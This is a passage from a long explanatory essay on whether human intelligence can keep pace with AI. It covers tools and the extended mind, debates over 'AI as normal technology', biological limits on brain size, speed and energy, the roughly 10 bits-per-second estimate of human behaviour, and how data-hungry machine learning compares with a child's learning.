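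Falling prices would not entirely solve the problem, because genetic enhancement works best before birth. tsvibt notes that editing an adult's brain cells would have a much weaker effect, since many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the best periods for learning have passed. A family that had to wait ten years for the price to fall could enhance its next child, but could not give the older one the same benefit.

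## Why tools and culture might keep humans level

Some people think humans can keep up with machines by using them as tools, without implants or edited genes. A hiker with a satellite receiver can already find her position more accurately than any ancient navigator could, though her neurons are no faster.

### Power without new biology

The best-known recent version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In a section headed "Human ability is not constrained by biology", Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the picture of a scale that ranks species by intelligence, with AI climbing past humans. They object that intelligence has no clear definition across species and can't be measured on one scale. They also think the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, so intelligence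 is the wrong thing to measure.

By that measure, most human gains have come from knowledge and tools. Modern humans differ little in biology from their ancestors. People who can alter the planet's climate are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan repeated the point in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he claimed that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit human performance in the vast majority of tasks.

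If human power grew while biology stayed the same, changes in biology cannot explain the growth, but biology can still limit it. A farmer can triple a harvest with fertiliser, yet the size of the field still affects how much the farm can produce. Two students with the same teachers and library can also reach very different levels in mathematics. Tools help only if the brain can use them, so a chimpanzee gains little from a library.

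Narayanan and Kapoor's other main point is that AI should be compared with people who are using AI, because people absorb new tools as they appear. They write that human intelligence is special because of "our ability to use tools and to subsume other intelligences into our own". They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

### Where a mind ends

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made an older philosophical argument for counting tools as part of the person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They count something in the world as part of a person's thinking when it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

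Clark and Chalmers's main example compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, so he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Otto always carries the notebook, finds things in it easily, and trusts what he reads there without checking, so they don't extend the claim to every book a person could consult.

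If they are right, the biological limits in this debate apply to only one part of a human mind. A fading memory matters less to someone whose mind includes a notebook. Many philosophers reply that the notebook only helps Otto think, and is no more part of his mind than glasses are part of his eyes. An AI system that a company can change overnight also fits the conditions less well than a notebook does.

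The more important difference is that the notebook does nothing by itself. Otto decides what to write down, when to look it up and what to do next. If an AI system made all those decisions better than he could, Otto and the system together might form a brilliant extended mind, but removing Otto's brain would not make it any worse.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have some important limits, notably speed. They concede that in chess, a person working with a program "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", but they think few real tasks are like chess. Where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

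In many other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the world and that no amount of thinking removes. They believe human performance is already close to that limit. Forecasting shows what they mean. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a candidate's real chance of winning is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

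(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and lower is better. When *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and someone who says 0.8 averages 0.22. Even an enormously intelligent machine could remove only the difference of 0.01. Chess has no comparable floor, because nothing in the game happens by chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor base two predictions on this. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They say this applies particularly to teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

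The condition about self-interest excludes much of the usual evidence on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that tested whether language models could change people's minds. Some of its tests only checked whether participants believed a claim after talking to the model. Others checked whether they would make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think success at either shows that AI could talk people into something dangerous. They also say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' poor calibration (being 90 percent sure of things that happen 75 percent of the time) or persuaders' limited patience. They set no deadline and give no number for "meaningfully". By 2026, critics were already claiming that both predictions had failed or soon would.

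Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded making the most accurate forecasts possible, so it would be odd if people had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that he had ignored their premise. They meant that trained people with modern tools come close to what is possible, not that a savanna-dweller could predict elections.

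They also explained there that the irreducible error is not fixed for all time, since better polling and training can lower it. Suppose a new kind of poll splits those 70 percent races into two equal groups, one with a 90 percent chance and the other with a 50 percent chance. The best possible average score falls from 0.21 to

(0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17.

So the disagreement is about whether machines can find such patterns where people cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, because forecasting takes fairly simple calculations that a good team can do with ordinary software. But a machine could also gain an advantage by taking in information faster than people can, a biological limit that Carlsmith lists. A system that read every local newspaper in a country each morning might notice things that a team of ten would miss.

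The result also depends heavily on which tools the human team may use. With simple tools, the team could lose to AI. If it may use the best AI forecaster, it can copy that system's answers and never do worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that progress in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. This is true, but it makes the prediction harder to test.

### Many kinds of intelligence

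Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, is also sceptical of superhuman AI, but his reasons concern the nature of intelligence more than the power of tools. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium, he makes five objections:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either.
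3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly relies most on the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators and search engines likewise exceed people in some ways and fall far short in others. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of thinking alien to ours, just as aeroplanes fly in a way no bird does. He thinks people will solve hard problems by combining these kinds of thinking with their own.

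This is a good objection to drawing a single line from mouse to Einstein to machine, but it doesn't rule out all comparison. If one hospital has better results than another for every operation it performs, patients can call it better without deciding which operations matter most. Likewise, a machine that beat humans on every dimension would be smarter on any scale. Kelly predicts that no single system will do this, and points out that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But factories replaced hand weavers without any single machine that could do everything a weaver did. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues would count a collective of millions of running copies of an AI as one superintelligence.

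Kelly argues against general-purpose minds on the grounds that every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many things, none of them very well. This is true of anything with a fixed amount of space or energy, including a brain, which has to fit inside one skull. But a data centre can hold many specialised systems, just as a kitchen has room for both a good knife and a good corkscrew.

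Kelly argues that any computer could run any computation only if it had unlimited time and memory. In practice, the material a system is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do quickly, so a very humanlike mind may need very humanlike tissue, which people already produce by having children. This counts against whole-brain emulation more than against AI in general. A machine does not have to think like a chemist to find better drugs than a chemist does, and Kelly himself calls the strangeness of AI its main asset.

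Kelly also asks why humans could not be the limit of intelligence. They could be, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the highest possible level on every dimension. He complained that AI's inputs were growing exponentially while its performance was not, but that complaint now looks weaker. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that performance on many AI tests has accelerated in recent years, and take it to suggest that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly.

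The last objection is to "thinkism", Kelly's term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Like Genewein and colleagues, he points out that research has to wait for experiments. Narayanan gives the example of medical trials, which often need thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years. However, such delays do little to keep humans level with machines, because a trial takes as long when a person designed the drug.

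### What the person adds

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that, even if AI should be compared with people who use it, those people may contribute very little. Someone who uses an AI system can always match it by following its recommendations, so AI can never outperform people who use it sensibly, however capable it becomes and however little they do. A beginner who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program, but we wouldn't say he has kept up with it.

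Human performance is a moving standard for superintelligence because people improve with their tools. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence by comparison with human experts who have only the technology of 2010.

They also describe a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". An AI system meets it if the system alone performs virtually as well as the system working with a large group of humans. In symbols, with *S* for the score on whatever is being tested, the human contribution is

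Δ = *S*(AI with people) − *S*(AI alone).

People are cognitively redundant when Δ is about zero across the board. The same subtraction also works for a single task.

The first example is chess, with invented numbers. A program finds the best move in 99 out of 100 difficult positions. A strong player working with it disagrees in ten of them, including the one where the program is wrong and she is right. If she overrules it all ten times, the pair gets 91 right, so Δ is −8. If she never overrules it, the pair gets 99 and Δ is zero. To improve on the program, she has to know which of her ten disagreements to trust, and if the program is much stronger than she is, she usually can't tell.

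Suppose a clinic wants software to book its appointments. An AI system following written instructions matches patients with doctors and rooms, but 8 of every 100 patients also need an interpreter. The instructions don't mention this because the receptionist has always remembered who those patients are. A software engineer learns this during a morning at the front desk and adds it to the instructions. Usable bookings rise from 92 to 100 per 100 patients, so Δ is 8.

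The clinic is an invented case, but Narayanan thinks much real software work is like this. He divides it into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that a person understands well enough to answer for. He estimates that writing the code was only about a third of the work to begin with, and it is the only part that AI is shrinking. People also help by catching errors. Narayanan's team tested AI models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability, which includes giving consistent results and detecting when a task has gone wrong, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Unlike the chess player, someone who asked for a flight to Paris can easily see that the system booked one to London.

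How long such contributions will last is less certain. The engineer helped the clinic because she talked to the receptionist, and an AI system that could do the same might make her unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay cites studies showing that professionals in many occupations benefit modestly from AI, but this doesn't settle the question. The redundancy test requires measuring how much people add to what AI can do, so researchers would also have to give the same work to the AI alone.

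Genewein and colleagues decided against the stricter definition, partly because people would still have to use a superintelligence to get results they find worthwhile. That is true, but the role is modest, like that of a customer who tells a tailor what he wants to wear and for what occasion. His instructions make the suit better, but they don't make him as good at sewing as the tailor.

### Later revisions

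Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their basic view but said more about what would prove it wrong. In the September 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems come to design better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement. Alexander expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years.

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It describes a "strong AGI" that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if anyone builds and deploys such a system within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen. They predict that for at least 50 years there will be many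 jobs in which humans outperform the best AI systems. This prediction is easier to test than their original claim because it has a date and compares people with the AI itself. They say that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, leaving people to control the systems and decide how to use them.

Narayanan's statements in 2026 go further in the same direction. The abstract of his May talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously". *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes him as telling the writer Yascha Mounk that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough. Humans would keep the "interstitial tasks", such as working out what to do next, because leaving these to AI would expose people to unknown unknowns. This reason for caution would still apply if machines could do these tasks better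 than humans.

In the July keynote, Narayanan describes a race between people using AI and AI acting alone. People can lose a race, so this is a change from 2025, when he and Kapoor saw no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people using it. He thinks people can win for the foreseeable future and hopes for what he calls "co-superintelligence", but he allows that this might become impossible in some distant future. Rees could agree with all of this, because he gave no date for machines taking the lead.

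## Limits of the brain: size, speed and energy

A brain could become more powerful by having more neurons, faster signals between them, or neurons that fire more often. All three require more space or energy, and each tends to make the others harder. Whether Rees is right that organic brains are near their limits depends on how severe these trade-offs are.

### Why bigger brains lose speed

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms. The best-known limit on its size is the birth canal, but caesarean sections can already bypass it. *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 review in Scientific American, deals mainly with the limits that would remain without that constraint.

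Brain size alone adds little to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. A larger body needs a larger brain to sense more skin and control more muscle. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as a mouse has a brain about 16^(3/4) = 8 times as heavy. The human brain is 7.5 times as large as this rule predicts, and a bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times.

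In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons. A larger neuron can connect to more neurons, but it takes up more room. The neurons therefore lie farther apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry their signals, so signals take longer to arrive. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. Doubling the speed requires four times the width, which takes four times the energy and sixteen times the cross-section. In a larger brain, the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two hemispheres, would have to thicken to keep them as well connected with no extra delay. Thickening it that much would push the hemispheres apart and cancel the benefit.

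Large brains cope by keeping most connections local. Neurons with similar functions form dense clusters, with few long-distance links between clusters. Some long links can still be fast. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, notes that mammal brains differ in volume by several thousandfold, yet their electrical rhythms have much the same frequencies. One proposed explanation is that a few very thick axons make up for the extra distance. A brain would then need to devote the large resources that speed requires only to its most important routes.

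Another partial solution, seen in primates, is to keep most neurons small. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, while doubling brain mass in rodents adds only 60 percent more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues compared brain cells across 41 mammal species, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later revision of the review. According to the same article, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain.

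### Noise, food and heat

Noise limits how small neurons can usefully be. A neuron produces its signals by opening and closing ion channels, which are protein gates in its membrane, and the random motion of molecules can open a gate by accident. A large neuron has so many gates that one accidental opening hardly matters, but a very thin axon has so few that one can set off a false signal.

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. If the gates on an axon's ion channels were stiffer, they would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to operate.

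The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the energy the body burns at rest, or about 20 watts out of roughly 100. Most of this energy goes to communication. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. They add that an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate, so doubling the rate takes about four times the space and energy. This helps explain why a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second.

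Food was once a severe limit on the brain. Herculano-Houzel points out that the other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day finding enough to eat. She thinks our ancestors could feed more neurons only because they learned to cook, which releases more calories from the same food. Today a 40-watt brain would need only about 410 extra kilocalories a day, roughly what a cheese sandwich provides. But all the extra energy would turn into heat, which the blood would have to carry away through vessels that also take up space.

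Laughlin's conclusion falls between Rees's view and Carlsmith's. He thinks cortical axons are close to their physical limit, but he doubts that the brain as a whole has a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns instead. The biologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that the design has little room left for improvement. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because all these animals evolved from similar cells and had limited energy to run their brains.

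### Ten bits per second

The brain has many fast parts, but Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *N* such options carries log₂ *N* bits, so a choice among eight carries three.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses typing as its main example. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. Most readers could complete "the next let", for example. The typist therefore conveys about 10 bits per second. The force of each keystroke isn't counted because it doesn't affect the text.

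The other estimates use the same method:

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times for two to ten lamps | 5 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | About 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
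| Playing *StarCraft* at peak speed | 1,000 actions a minute, at one bit each | 17 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | About 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Speed multiplied by information per syllable | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | Two objects out of 1,000 in half a second | 40 |

Blindfolded cube solving is an especially useful example because competitors study the cube before they turn it. The two stages take about the same time, so slow fingers cannot be the main reason for the low rate.

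Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The rates for speech and reading are several times higher, although Zheng and Meister say the speech figure does not fully correct for redundancy in language. Their calculation for the game *Tetris* also seems to contain an error. They allow 36 placements for each piece, or about 5.2 bits, and three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second, not the 7 they report. These differences do not change the order of magnitude much.

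At 10 bits per second, a lifetime adds up to surprisingly little. Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 470,000 waking hours:

470,000 × 3,600 × 10 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about 2 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory card. Zheng and Meister calculate a more generous limit for a person who memorises without sleeping for 100 years, and still get less than 4 gigabytes. (They describe this person as working at the pace of a card-memory champion, but the champion's 18 bits per second would give about 7.) By comparison, they estimate that the connections between neurons could store around 50 terabytes. How much a person can learn from so little is a separate question.

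The senses take in far more. Each cone, a light-sensitive cell used for daytime vision, can signal about 100 levels of brightness and change about 20 times a second, which gives it a capacity of roughly 270 bits per second. The 6 million cones in one eye could therefore transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding this to 1 billion and dividing by 10 bits per second gives a ratio of 100 million, which Meister calls "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

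That ratio depends heavily on where you measure. The eye compresses its signals before sending them to the brain, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. Xie and Alanwar report another estimate of about 10 million, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig eyes. With these figures the ratio falls to 10 million or 1 million, which is still enormous.

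### What the estimate leaves out

The main published criticism comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. In a comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, they argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. A hiker who talks while crossing wet rocks constantly adjusts her feet, but a count based on her words would leave out these adjustments. Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

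Jiang explains that the count is so low because it includes only choices that affect the outcome of a task. When someone turns one side of a Rubik's cube, the count includes the choice of turn but not the work of gripping the cube, moving the fingers and correcting their position. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a great deal because the listener already knows the language and the situation. Jiang also says that the measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain.

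Zheng and Meister also consider unconscious learning. In some experiments, raising kittens surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, which amounts to only about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)). But children also learn to recognise hundreds of faces and voices without trying, and we can't tell how much information that takes from a calculation about one simple regularity.

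A more basic problem in comparing minds is that bits per second do not measure the quality of a choice. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so picking one conveys at most about 5 bits. That limit is the same for a beginner and the world champion, although the champion chooses better moves.

Slow neurons do not explain the limit either. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, about the same rate as a whole person. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, a region important for decisions, needs a billion neurons. A fruit fly manages flight, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000.

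Zheng and Meister think the limit exists in large part because people do one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. This may have begun with simple animals that used their brains to follow a smell and could swim in only one direction at once. If so, the bottleneck comes from how the brain is organised, and larger brains or faster axons might not remove it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". If he is right, implants may not help people think faster, though he admits that nobody really knows why the limit exists.

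### Neurons and transistors

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the brain's speed with that of processors and of light. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor can run at 2 gigahertz, or 2 billion steps a second, which is 10 million times as fast. Signals travel along axons at up to about 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, about 2.5 million times as fast.

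These ratios compare parts, and the speed of a part does not determine the intelligence of the whole. The crystal in an ordinary quartz watch only keeps time, yet it vibrates 32,768 times a second, more than 160 times the top firing rate of a neuron.

The brain makes up for slow parts by using a vast number of them at once. *Artificial Stupidity* reports one estimate that matching a brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and another, from Bostrom, that puts the maximum at about 10¹⁷. A processor core that performed one operation per step at 2 gigahertz would manage 2 × 10⁹ per second, so matching one brain would take between 50,000 and 50 million cores. The brain's parallelism therefore offsets much or all of the core's speed advantage.

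AI chips narrow the gap because they also do many calculations at once. The leading chips perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on a kilowatt of power. At that rate, matching a brain would take a tenth of a chip and about 100 watts on the lower estimate, or 100 chips and 100 kilowatts on the higher one. The brain, which uses 20 watts, would then be between five and 5,000 times as energy-efficient. This range assumes that an operation in a chip does as much useful work as one in the brain, which nobody has shown.

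The brain uses little energy compared with computers, but far more than the physical minimum. *Brain activity and cognition* cites Laughlin's measurement that a blowfly uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to process one bit of visual information. The theoretical minimum for erasing a bit at the fly's temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly 17 million times less. This leaves a lot of room for more efficient hardware, even if neurons themselves cannot become more efficient.

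Zheng and Meister expect machines to exceed humans at every task because computing power doubles every two years. They imagine roads rebuilt for vehicles that think at thousands of bits per second, and say people should then stay off them, as snails should avoid highways. But growth in computing power supports only a forecast of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, meaning a mind equivalent to a human's that runs faster.

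### Whether machines escape these limits

Machines face limits similar to those Rees describes in brains. Transistors, like axons, become unreliable as they shrink. Scientific American warned in 2011 that at about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of a single boron atom could make a transistor unpredictable. But engineers can start again with a new kind of transistor, while evolution can only modify existing cells.

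Distance matters in computers too, and a data centre is much more spread out than a brain relative to its processing speed. Light travels just 15 centimetres during one step of a 2-gigahertz processor, so a signal needs at least 2,000 steps to cross a 300-metre data centre. A signal on the brain's fastest axons can cross 15 centimetres in about 1.25 milliseconds, a quarter of the interval between spikes even when a neuron fires 200 times a second. Data centre designers keep most communication local, as evolution did in the brain. Computers still have an enormous advantage in absolute terms, because light could cross a computer 375 kilometres wide in the time a signal on those axons takes to cross the brain.

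The brain largely avoids the problem of moving data in and out of memory, because the same connections that store what a person has learned also take part in thinking. A computer usually keeps memory and processing apart. Suppose an AI model fills one terabyte and its memory can deliver eight terabytes per second. If the model needs all its stored numbers to produce each word, it cannot write more than eight words per second, however fast its processors are. Engineers can divide the model among many chips that read their parts at the same time, but the chips then have to communicate more.

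Machines compare worst with the brain on power use, but this is also where they have the most room to expand. The largest AI data centres now draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and enough for 50 million brains. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the buildings also need elaborate cooling. Expansion depends on generators, power lines and money, and any of these can take years to secure. Even so, a company can add more buildings, an option with no equivalent for a brain confined to the skull.

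The brain's energy efficiency also protects people from machine competition less than it might seem to. If the higher estimate is right and a machine needs 100 kilowatts to do the work of one brain, its electricity would cost $10 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would cost much more, but skilled human work, such as a lawyer's, is also expensive.

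## Limits on learning and on sharing what is learned

Skilled human work is expensive partly because it takes so long to learn. A law firm cannot copy its best lawyer's knowledge into a new recruit, who has one brain and a few decades to catch up. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths (2020) argues that much of what is distinctive about human thinking is explained by people's limited time to learn, limited computing power, and limited ways of passing on what they know.

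The limits make one another worse. Someone who is short of time cannot add a second brain to work faster, and getting help from other people means explaining the problem to them.

### What the three limits produce

Because time is limited, people have to learn quickly from few examples. For example, they could not safely wait to see thousands of tigers before learning to recognise one. They can learn this way because they start with useful expectations. A toddler who hears the word "rabbit" while someone points at one usually assumes that it means the whole animal and not its ears. Machine-learning researchers call such expectations inductive bias, a term that covers every influence on a learner's conclusions other than the data.

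Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied many of these expectations, in something like the way that developers train an AI model on a large body of data before giving it a particular job. He compares this with metalearning, in which a program learns how to learn. In one common version, the program looks for starting settings θ that make the total error

Σ *L*ₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇*L*ₜ(θ),

as small as possible. Here *L*ₜ is the error on task *t*, and φₜ is the result of adjusting the settings once, by a step of size α, to do better on that task. The program is therefore looking for a starting point from which a little practice helps a lot on many different tasks. The single adjustment corresponds to what one person learns in a lifetime, and the search for a starting point corresponds to evolution.

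The comparison is limited because the human genome is small. Its roughly 3 billion letters would fit in about 750 megabytes. Evolution could pass on good ways of learning in that space, but not most of the detailed knowledge that a large language model stores.

People break problems into parts because their computation is limited. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions follow little pattern, and a computer has to look them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. The instructions for their method fit in a short booklet.

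Griffiths describes this as a choice about how much thinking to do. If a way of thinking *c* leads to a decision with expected value *U*(*c*), and the thinking itself costs *C*(*c*), the best choice is the one that maximises

*U*(*c*) − *C*(*c*).

A driver who spends ten minutes comparing routes to save four minutes on the road loses six minutes overall.

Griffiths points out that a system with enough computing power would not need subgoals, because it could plan all the way to the end. He thinks this is why Go experts found some moves by AI programs alien. Machines need subgoals less than people do, but their computing power is also limited, and today's language models still work through hard problems in written steps.

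Limited communication gives people a reason to develop teaching, language and institutions that outlast their members. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for a system that could send its experience to another copy of itself. People have to communicate what they have learned before they die.

A society can still learn things that none of its members could work out alone. Suppose that half of 100 farmers believe in planting early and half in planting late, and that this year's harvests are three times as likely if the early planters are right than if the late planters are. If the next generation copies farmers in proportion to how well their beliefs explained the harvests, about 75 will plant early and 25 late. Someone who started out undecided and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would give the two beliefs the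 same 75% and 25% probabilities. The farmers reach this result without anyone doing the calculation, but it takes them a generation.

### How much people and machines take in

Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute through all 470,000 waking hours of an 80-year life would hear

150 × 60 × 470,000 ≈ 4.2 billion words.

In 2020, Griffiths compared human experience with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To say that much, a person speaking continuously would have needed to start over 5,000 years ago, under the earliest Egyptian pharaohs. More recent models use far more text. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger version of its latest model on 33 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is roughly 25 trillion words, which would take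 about 6,000 lifetimes of nonstop listening to hear.

Real people hear much less than the maximum. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate that a 13-year-old may have encountered only about 100 million words, which works out at two hours and twenty minutes of speech a day. DeepSeek's model had about 250,000 times as much. (The paper puts the gap between children and ordinary language models at three to four orders of magnitude, but its own example, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, makes it about five.)

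Machines can take in far more data than any person, but people can learn to talk and reason from far less. Which advantage matters more depends on the task. A patient with an unusual combination of common symptoms may do best with a machine that has read every published case. But if doctors have described only six people with her disease, she needs someone who can learn a lot from six cases. Griffiths cites particle physics and cosmology as sciences where data are similarly scarce.

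Machines can also produce some of their own data. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, had practised for the equivalent of several human lifetimes in simulated games. Genewein and colleagues think that practice in simulations and in the real world may make up for a shortage of good human writing. This works best where the computer can check the result, as in a board game, but no simulation can show how those six patients would have responded to a different drug.

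The word counts also exaggerate the human advantage. DeepSeek's model can discuss organic chemistry and medieval law, which few 13-year-olds can. The 13-year-old has also spent years seeing and handling things, which word counts leave out. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so a fair test would give people and machines similar data and compare them on the same skill.

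### Training machines on a child's data

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, comes close to such a test. Researchers compete to build the best language model from about as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods and models similar enough to people to help explain how children learn. The two standard tracks allow 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, or 100 million, roughly what a child hears by age 12. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

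A common test of the models checks whether they assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The full test has 67,000 pairs covering 12 areas of grammar.

*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of video recordings that captured what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. The models improved acceptably on grammar with more data, but on word meanings and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on artificially generated text. Results also varied a good deal from one child's data to another's.

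The machines' weakness on meaning is better evidence that transcripts leave out much of what children learn from than that machines cannot learn as efficiently as children. A child who hears "ball" can usually see the ball, throw it and watch the dog chase it, while the model gets only the word.

The competition is also easier than childhood. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), its rules let a model go through the text ten times and set no limit on computing power, whereas no child hears every conversation ten times. If extra computation can replace some of the missing data, developers can narrow the gap in a way that parents cannot. The best model for language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025 was trained to guess hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

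Some human limits may even help machines. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that language models learned better from a child-sized amount of data when their memory for recent words faded as a person's does. They also became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so the change did not make them more human in every way. The result suggests that engineers can add a human limit to a machine if it helps learning, whereas people cannot remove their own harmful limits.

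Children still seem to learn more about the world from little data than machines do, and none of this shows that machines have caught up. The case that children will always keep this lead is weaker. The theory behind the ideal agent AIXI sets a maximum for how much any learner can get from its data, and there is no obvious reason to think the human brain has reached it.

### Mortal computation

Humans have a more fundamental disadvantage in sharing knowledge than in learning it. Geoffrey Hinton traces this disadvantage to hardware in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

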